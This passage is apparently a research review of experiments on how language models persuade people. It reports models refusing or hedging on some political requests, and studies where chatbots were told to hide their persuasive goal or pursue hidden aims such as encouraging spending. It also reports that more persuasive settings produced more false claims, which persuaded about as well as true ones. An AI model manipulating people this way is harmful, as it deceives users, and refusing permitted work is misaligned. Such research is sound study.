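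The result from a shorter version of the conversation is harder to reconcile with the slope of 0.30. Asked to keep its replies as short as possible while still persuading, GPT-4 wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the short version should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the ordinary one. Instead, it reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The slope may not apply here, because conspiracy beliefs differ from policy opinions and the two projects used different models to count claims. Still, the experiment suggests that a model needs some relevant evidence to persuade but may not need a large amount.

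The condition without facts has a weakness too. GPT-4 replaced the facts with far more stories and metaphors, so its arguments differed in more than their lack of facts. Chen and colleagues warn that forbidding a model to use facts may also degrade its performance more generally, so some of the seven-point loss could reflect clumsy replies.

### Conversations and static messages

In the 707-issue project, conversations persuaded people more than 200-word messages did, but a nine-minute conversation also let the model write more text and make more arguments, so the result doesn't show that interaction itself is persuasive.

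Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to isolate interaction and tailoring. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, in one of four ways:

- A generic message gave strong arguments that could have gone to anyone.
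- A tailored message used the participant's answers to earlier questions about themselves.
- A direct conversation of six turns presented arguments and responded to replies.
- A motivational interview, also of six turns, encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected the persuasive effect to rise in that order, but it did not. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, and it had no significant effect on immigration. It was also the only approach in which the model supplied no new information or arguments.

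Sample size is one reason for the different conclusions. Argyle and colleagues divided each sample among six conditions, two of them controls, so each condition had about 300 people if the groups were equal. They calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, which would have been enough to find the 3-point advantage in the 707-issue project. But if conversation multiplies the effect of a message by 1.41 to 1.52, as it did in that project, it would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points to a message that shifts opinion by 3 points, which is at the limit of what their experiments could detect.

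Argyle and colleagues' experiment also differed in using an older model and deliberately divisive issues, and its participants spent a few minutes at most on the arguments. The researchers checked that the core arguments were similar in all four conditions. If conversation works mainly by letting a model make more arguments, it should add little when the arguments are kept similar.

Costello and colleagues compared the formats again in their second study, with 903 conspiracy believers and GPT-5.2. The single message in this study responded to what the participant had written about their belief. Compared with an unrelated chat, the message reduced belief by 10.3 points and a full conversation reduced it by 13.1. The message's effect was therefore about 79% as large as the conversation's, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

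The table compares the results. The figures for UK policies follow from the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues reported.

| Topic and model | Static message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| UK policies, GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| UK policies, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| US immigration and schools, GPT-4 | about 2.5 to 4 | about 2.5 to 4 |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 |

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 Hebrew speakers discussed five policy questions or read paragraphs about them. People changed 19.2% of their yes/no answers after chatting with a GPT-4 bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With 50 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of seven percentage points. It also had no control group, so some of those answers might have changed anyway.

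*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments and facts as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. People rated the chatbot best and thought the topic was more important afterwards. This is some evidence that conversation helps even when the facts stay the same, but it is based on people's own impressions of the experience.

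A conversation with a current model probably persuades people more than a single message from one, by perhaps a quarter to a half. Much of the advantage may come from the extra arguments. A campaign might still do better with single messages, because it could reach many more people with them for the same effort.

### Models from four companies

Chen and colleagues compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the two experiments described earlier, on in-state tuition for immigrants and the minimum wage. The August 2025 experiment had 12,988 participants, about twice as many as the November one. The table shows the effects on the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, in percentage points. The November figures are averages over both issues and both sides.

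| Company | August model | Tuition | Minimum wage | November model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive model on both issues in both experiments, and Grok was usually the least. The order in between is uncertain, because the August estimates have standard errors of just over one point. The November averages have standard errors of three to five points, mainly because the effects varied widely between issues and sides. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, Claude led Grok by 6 points. When the chatbots argued against a policy, though, GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude.

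The models almost never refused. Chen and colleagues found one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for its own.

The August experiment also included a real campaign-style video in favour of in-state tuition. It raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between chatbots and advertisements. The newer models may be more persuasive, but the gap may also reflect the time spent, since the video lasted 43 seconds and the conversations took several minutes.

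The next table compares the information strategy with a plain request to persuade for each of these models.

| Model | Plain request | Information strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
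| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

The information strategy made no clear difference on average. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough that chance could explain them, but the losses for OpenAI's models are large and appeared in both experiments. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain request and the least persuasive with the information strategy. Comparisons of how persuasive companies' models are therefore need to specify the instructions.

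The losses are especially puzzling because two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, gained more than average from the same strategy in the 707-issue project. The cause is probably specific to the later versions or to these two American issues, rather than a lasting feature of OpenAI's models.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. With the plain request, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. Each extra point on the five-point rating for calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on the five-point agreement scale. Ratings for sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change.

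These associations may not be causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, so the change of opinion may have come before the suggestion. Opinions also changed less in conversations with more rebuttals, but that may be because a chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing. Randomly assigning the techniques would be a better test. The petition experiments did assign strategies at random, and information still did well at changing attitudes.

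### Newer models and disclosure

In their 2026 experiments on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, in line with Claude's earlier lead. But every model in these policy experiments used the information strategy, which had helped Claude and hurt GPT in the four-company comparison. The petition experiments also used Claude Opus 4.6, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and others.

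Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested GPT-5.6 in July 2026 on 1,500 adults in Britain, using the information strategy and 60 issues from the 707-issue project. Among participants who received no disclosure about the chatbot, support for its position rose by 12.6 points. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is more persuasive than the earlier models, because the researchers chose issues on which chatbots had already been relatively persuasive and measured the change from before to after the conversation, with no neutral conversation for comparison.

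The study mainly tested whether disclosure would make the chatbot less persuasive. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as with the label alone.

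Costello and colleagues also warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and found no detectable loss of persuasion. This is compatible with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval extended to a reduction of 6.1 points, more than half of the original effect. The disclosures also differed, since a general warning is milder than showing someone an order to conceal the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole disclosure together, so they cannot tell whether people were reacting to the attempt to persuade them or to the attempt to hide it.

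## Accuracy and consistency of the generated arguments

Language models change opinions partly by making many factual claims, which readers rarely have time to check. Researchers measuring accuracy have even more claims to check. Hackenburg and colleagues' 707-issue project produced 466,769, so they used a language model to check them.

### Checking claims at scale

GPT-4o extracted the claims from 668,823 messages. A second version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, then rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), gave a short reason and linked to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

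The two professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 messages also rated their accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88), close to the correlation of 0.87 for the claim counts.

These correlations are high enough to support comparisons between conditions, but they are weaker evidence that any single percentage is accurate. If the model rated every message ten points higher than the professionals did, the correlation would be the same, but more claims would pass the threshold of 50. The researchers also chose the 198 messages to cover the range of accuracy evenly, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be with ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how well the checker handles other models'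 claims.

When GPT-4.5 used strategies other than information, the checker rated 70% of its claims accurate in the project's second study and 82% in the third. Both studies drew on the same issues, so the absolute accuracy figures seem less stable than the comparisons within a study.

### Accuracy when a model supplies more facts

Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, with an average score of 77. Accuracy fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to supply facts and evidence.

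| Model | Claims rated accurate, other strategies | Claims rated accurate, information strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The information strategy also raised the number of claims that the March 2025 GPT-4o made per conversation, from fewer than 10 under other strategies to more than 25. If the numbers were exactly 10 and 25, the average number of accurate claims per conversation would roughly double, from 7.8 to 15.5, while the average number of inaccurate claims would more than quadruple, from 2.2 to 9.5.

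Bigger models were more accurate when the researchers trained them all in the same way, but this pattern did not hold among commercial models. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The inaccuracy rate of GPT-3.5, which is over two years older, was about 13 percentage points lower. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. In the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average conversation.

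### Whether false claims persuade better

Falsehoods might be what makes these models persuasive, because there is no limit to how dramatic an invented statistic can be, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, a senior author of the project, favours the second explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He argues that a model that has to give many facts eventually runs out of good ones and has to use worse ones.

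The researchers tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information strategy, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The result is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because such a small increase would have a visible effect only if false claims were extraordinarily powerful.

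Other results support the by-product explanation better. Across all conditions in the project, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. Supervised fine-tuning made the open models' claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without detectably changing how persuasive the models were.

Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75). A false claim therefore seems to persuade about as well as a true one. If so, a model that has run out of true claims can still become more persuasive by adding false ones.

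Participants' own judgment provided little protection against inaccurate claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Asking about lying may have missed some doubts, since a person can suspect that a figure is wrong without thinking anyone lied. But inaccurate claims were also associated with the feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were.

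Accuracy depends heavily on the model. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model that argued about policy the same information strategy, but some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Claims for candidates on the left and right

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested whether models can change people's views of candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants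 knew that it would try to persuade them. The models in the experiments included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

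Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump in 2024, which probably explains much of the gap between the countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a further experiment that fits this explanation. It concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people are likely to have firm views, and the effects reached double digits.

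The researchers also checked thousands of the models' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate (Donald Trump in the United States, Pierre Poilievre in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland). Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern, so political bias in the model that checked the claims is unlikely to be the only cause.

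Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares the result to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. A model trained on such material could reproduce its errors. Vargiu and Nai likewise suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models contain. But a model that repeats a candidate's case will also repeat that candidate's mistakes, and three elections are too few to tell whether the errors reflect the right in general or three particular politicians.

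In the United States, the model arguing for Trump was both less accurate and less persuasive than the other model. The two models were trying to persuade different people, so this doesn't prove that inaccuracy weakened the case for Trump, but it gives no sign that inaccuracy helped.

Fact-checks like these judge each claim separately. In Waldron's account, Rand points out that an argument made of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, so an argument could score 100% and still be unfair.

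### Refusals and opposing views

A model can also undermine a persuasion experiment by refusing to argue or by including arguments for the other side. Outright refusals are rare in these experiments, as the four-company comparison showed, but models respond differently to other political requests.

In 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues tested five leading models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave the models pairs of requests from opposite sides of a political dispute and recorded how often a model refused, added unrequested hedges or counterarguments, and treated the two requests alike.

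| Model | Refused | Added opposing views | Treated both sides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% | 53% |

Models included opposing views far more often than they refused. This did not make them less even-handed, because a model that adds caveats to both sides treats the two sides alike. But it means that a request for a one-sided argument often produces a milder one than the requester wanted.

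*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which examines how models help people write about issues in the Swedish election, uses a scale that separates texts giving only one side from texts that overwhelmingly favour one side but include a caveat. It counts refusals separately. A check that records only which side a text supports would miss the difference between the first two. Persuasion researchers could use such a scale to check whether the arguments from two models, or for two sides of an issue, were similarly one-sided.

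Refusals depend on the task as well as the topic. *MillStone* (2025) asked models for their own positions on controversial issues. Claude Opus 4 refused 77% of the time on American socialism and 74% of the time on reparations for slavery, while other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Claude's refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments about the issue, even balanced ones. A persuasion prompt likewise gives the model material to work with and doesn't ask for its own opinion, which may be why it rarely leads to a refusal.

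Models from the same developer can also differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested six models on paired questions about international conflicts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21% of the time, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20B refused less than 1% of the time. Qwen3.5-397B fully refused exactly one of the two questions in 12% of pairs. One-sided refusals are a particular problem when comparing how well a model argues each side, because one argument is missing.

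### Arguing for and against

Models tend to argue for a position more fully than they argue against it. To study this and other differences, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. They asked for ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones for each combination of model, language and topic, or about 74,000 passages in total.

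Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. In the uneven pairs, the supporting side had received more help 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and all 11 models showed this pattern. The opposing passages also contained more hedging, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Models refused only about 1% of all requests, but they refused to write against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to write for it. Three models accounted for most of this difference.

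Models from three developers graded the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the model. But the ratings agreed on which side usually received more help and on the most uneven topics, which were gender, immigration and climate change.

It is less clear whether the models favoured the left or supported positions more easily than they opposed them. Amayuelas and colleagues don't treat support as a fixed political direction, because the positions included "security measures" and "defense operations" as well as "gender policies", "migration flows" and "environmental policies". But on the three worst topics, people on the left usually favour the supporting side, so both explanations remain possible.

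Phan and colleagues collected examples of such a difference. When asked for a strong criticism of Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote nearly 500 words and listed ten kinds of harm. When given the equivalent request about Islam, it declined to write what it called a "blanket attack" and offered criticisms of particular laws and movements instead. Someone who saw only one of these replies might find it reasonable.

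Uneven arguments complicate any experiment that uses both sides of an issue. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, a chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others. If the arguments against basic income contained more hedging, any smaller effect they had could be due to the writing rather than the audience.

Training can make a model treat opposing sides more evenly. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced framing and for helping both sides fully. After training, it treated 98% of paired requests alike, up from 82%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. It still added opposing views to 43% of its replies.

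### Changes in wording, language and version

Small changes in a request can noticeably change the text. Amayuelas and colleagues measured this by placing each of their neutral passages on a line between the same model's supporting and opposing passages. Differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic accounted for 88% of the variation in position.

The ten passages in each group came from ten different prompts. The variation was the same at a temperature of 0, which largely removes chance from the choice of words, so the researchers attribute it to how the prompts were worded. But the prompts also differed in format and topic, since one might be for an editorial about economic effects and another for a report about ethics. Part of the 88% is probably also measurement error, because people's ratings of individual passages correlated at only about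 0.34 with the automatic scores, while two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 with each other.

The researchers estimated that replacing one neutral phrase with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved a passage by 0.16 units on their scale. This was nearly twice the effect of changing the model (0.09), but smaller than the effect of changing the language (0.28). The effect of language also varied by topic, so no language was consistently further toward one side.

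These results are for neutral requests, which let the model lean either way. When instructed to argue one side, the models usually did. In 95% of the combinations, the average supporting passage scored closer to the supporting end of the line than the average opposing passage did. Wording probably affects how strongly a model argues more often than it affects which side the model takes.

Models can also deviate from precise instructions in consistent ways. In one condition of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues wanted the AI's messages to match the average length of the debaters' messages. Some models regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. For example, if the target was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, the prompt would request (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words for the rest.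 In the experiment, the AI's messages ended up averaging 55 words, close to the debaters' 54.

Differences between versions are harder for researchers to control because developers make the changes. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in both persuasiveness and accuracy, even though many users would regard their names as the same. An experiment whose model is identified only as "GPT-4o" is therefore difficult to repeat or compare with another.

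The same model version can behave differently depending on how people access it. Anthropic adds a system prompt about even-handedness when people use Claude Opus 4.7 on its website, but not when researchers or companies connect to the model directly. When Phan and colleagues added this prompt to their tests, the model's score for consistent tone and framing between opposing subjects rose from 39% to 51%. Its score for doing what the user requested fell from 64% to 52%, mainly because it helped only partly where it had previously helped fully. In most persuasion experiments, researchers connect to models directly, so the results may overstate how one-sided the same model would be on its developer's website.

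### How similar the arguments are

A model can write many versions of an argument without adding many new ideas. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by models and people on the same contested questions. Given only the question, the models repeatedly made the same main argument, often one that a person had also made, and took weaker stances than the human writers. When prompted for more variety, they produced some of the other arguments people had used and some that no person had raised, but rarely the more distinctive human ones.

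*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found similar repetition in answers to general open-ended questions. Across 42 models, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. Rewording the prompt lowered this only to 0.78. This need not contradict the large effect of wording in *Clash of Languages*, because two texts can share most of their content and still lean slightly differently. *Clash of Languages* also varied the subject and type of text, which rewording alone does not change.

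Models also repeat points within a debate. In an example from *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), a model claimed that art "can be assessed objectively" and later that it "can be evaluated objectively". A count of factual claims could include such a point twice, so 25 claims in a conversation may contain fewer than 25 separate reasons.

Models also address people in repetitive ways. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 reply to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the person who wrote the post, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Among human replies that had changed someone's mind, expressions of trust were the second least common of the nine types the researchers measured. These are older models,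 and newer ones may reply differently.

Because of this similarity, 50 messages from one model may test only a few arguments. Their effects can still differ, as the 3.4-point spread between messages in the 2024 study showed. But a model's average may depend heavily on whether the argument it uses most suits the issue, and adding more messages from the same prompt would not show how well a different argument would have worked.

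## Scoring persuasiveness with models instead of people

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive. Detecting a one-point difference between two messages can take thousands of participants per group, so a researcher with 50 prompts and ten issues can't test every combination properly. Other experiments would be unethical. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of AI-written disinformation, whose real-world effect researchers could measure only by releasing it to the public.

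Researchers have tried using models in place of human participants. They may ask a model to judge which of two texts is more persuasive, have a model play a person who gives an opinion before and after reading an argument, or build a predictor of how much a text will change people's opinions. These methods are cheap and fast, but their scores are often a poor match for the actual changes in people's opinions.

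### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

Researchers use "persuasiveness" for three quantities: how persuasive a text seems to a judge, how persuasive its readers say it is, and how far its readers' opinions move. Only the third is the persuasive effect that the large experiments measure. In the voice study on feminism, participants' ratings of the conversations did not reflect the differences in how far opinions moved.

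Readers' ratings of a message's persuasiveness are somewhat related to their opinions. A meta-analysis of 40 results, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), found a correlation of 0.41 after correcting for measurement error. But such correlations usually compare readers, while a campaign choosing between two leaflets needs to compare messages.

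| Reader | Message | Rating of the message | Support for the policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | A | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | B | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | B | 30 | 40 |

Across the four readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.88. But message A has the higher average rating (60 versus 50), while readers support the policy more after message B (60 versus 50). People who like a policy tend to rate any argument for it highly, which can produce a high correlation even when ratings don't show which message is more persuasive.

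### Model judges and Bradley-Terry scores

A model judge usually compares texts in pairs, because choosing the better of two is easier than giving one text a mark out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a score for each text. It gives text i a positive strength p_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose text A beats text B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of 100. A is then 60/40 = 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 75/25 = 3 times as strong as C. If C has a strength of 1, B has 3 and A has 4.5. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 4.5 / 5.5 = 82% of comparisons, even if the judge never saw that pair. With more texts, usually no set of strengths matches every result exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins most likely.

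The formula gives each text one fixed strength, so it can't represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The scores are also relative. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged, and one of 20 leaflets will rank first even if none of them changes anyone's opinion.

Model judges agree with people moderately well about which text seems more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model matched the majority choice of human judges on 72% of argument pairs, while two individual judges agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's choice. *MA²P* (2026), which tested a system for improving persuasive dialogues, found agreement of 0.549 between GPT-4o-mini and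 human judges, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pauli and colleagues' scorer, trained on the Persuasive-Pairs judgements, likewise estimates how persuasive the language seems.

Model scores agree much less closely with measured opinion change. When Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 experiment, the model's scores did not correlate well with the human results. The company suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task needs.

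In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested existing scoring prompts on a larger scale. In their experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to spend money. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion.

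Eight of the nine scores had essentially no correlation with the size of the shift. The exception, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137 and so accounts for about 2% of the variation. Most of the other prompts were designed to detect lies or manipulative tactics, and Shen and colleagues point out that they may still do that well. Much of the variation in shifts also comes from differences between people, so the persuasiveness rating might do better at ranking average shifts across many readers, though the study did not test this.

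The same gap could affect training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), fine-tuning a model on persuasive examples raised the average attitude change it produced by 73%. Training it further to produce the preferred reply of a pair brought no significant improvement. The paper suggests that winning comparisons and changing attitudes may be different goals, or that the model may have already learned most of what it could from the data in the first stage.

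### Ranking debaters by votes and by concessions

Human judges can produce a misleading ranking too. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 debaters in two ways. The debaters were 13 computer science students and 9 versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, some with extra software to plan replies or look up arguments. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

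For one ranking, crowd workers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, and the researchers converted the 9,702 judgements into Bradley-Terry scores. All nine models ranked above all thirteen students.

The other ranking was based on debate outcomes under formal rules, where a debater lost if they conceded the opponent's claim or withdrew their own. A student came first in this ranking, and students took five of the top ten places. The two models that the crowd had ranked highest placed 13th and 14th.

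Robinson and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically. That may be partly right, but the debate outcomes are a doubtful measure of logic. The software that ran each model also decided whether that model had conceded, so a stubborn model could outrank a reasonable one, and some pairs of models never debated each other.

Individual crowd workers often disagreed, with an agreement of only 0.188, but the ranking of debaters was stable. Left-leaning judges alone produced almost the same ranking as all the judges together, and right-leaning judges produced a similar one, partly because each group's votes also count toward the overall ranking. With enough votes, noisy judgements can produce a dependable ranking of how persuasive the debaters seem. More votes wouldn't show how far the debaters move opinions, which neither method measured.

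### Simulated persuadees

Having a model play the person being persuaded seems closer to a real experiment, because the researcher can ask for its opinion before and after an argument. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. One copy of Llama 2 played a climate sceptic who began by calling climate change a hoax. Another copy, the convincer, gave a single argument, and the sceptic then said whether it was convinced.

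The researchers ran 100 dialogues for each combination of ten argument styles and three levels of stubbornness. Arguments that expressed trust or offered emotional support convinced the moderate sceptic more than half the time. Stubborn sceptics were convinced less often, though this partly reflects Llama 2 following an instruction to be hard to convince.

Crowd workers then compared pairs of the arguments. They and the simulated sceptic preferred the same four styles overall: knowledge, trust, status (showing respect or admiration) and support. But people put factual knowledge far ahead of the other styles, while the moderate sceptic ranked it fourth. Breum and colleagues showed people only arguments that had already convinced the sceptic, so the comparison couldn't reveal arguments that work on people but fail on Llama 2. The workers also chose the more convincing text but did not report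 whether their own views had changed.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. They had eight models play the role of the poster, read each reply separately, and report whether it had changed their view.

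The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time because half the replies had succeeded. Their agreement with the posters, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models erred in very different directions. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead, its acceptance rate fell to about 20%. All eight models became harder to persuade in this role. A simulated rate of persuasion can therefore depend more on which model is used and how its role is worded than on the arguments.

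The models and the posters responded similarly to some features, such as longer replies and links to sources. But posters were more likely to change their view when a reply added new content, while models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion succeeded with 42% of posters and 24% of the models on average, though they made up only about 1% of replies.

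Some disagreement between the models and the posters is to be expected. A poster may have changed their mind only after further discussion, which counts as a failure for the first reply in the data, and a human reader would also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction. Still, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that people don't.

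### Tracing belief over several turns

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, not just at the beginning and end. Of 84 people, 44 finished about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 0–100 scale, and 40 finished about 44 points closer. The second group typically shifted early and then moved partway back.

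This is some evidence that a modest average shift can include a few large changes of mind. But the sample is small, and the method would divide people into two groups even if their shifts varied smoothly. Asking for an opinion after every message may also affect the answers.

The researchers then tested simulated persuadees with a persuader that only repeated a line such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. Repetition moved an ordinary model playing the persuadee about 8 points more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one case about internet censorship, repetition shifted the rating from 3 to 92, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it.

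Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee with an explicit set of beliefs. For the proposition that social media are making people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate claims, and each claim slightly raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. Those changes then change the probability of the main proposition, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Repetition changed this persuadee's beliefs less than real arguments did.

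Changing the simulator also changed the ranking of persuaders. The repeating persuader ranked second out of six with the ordinary simulated persuadee, ahead of four leading models, but last with the explicit-belief version. No human trial compared the six, but the last-place ranking is much more plausible.

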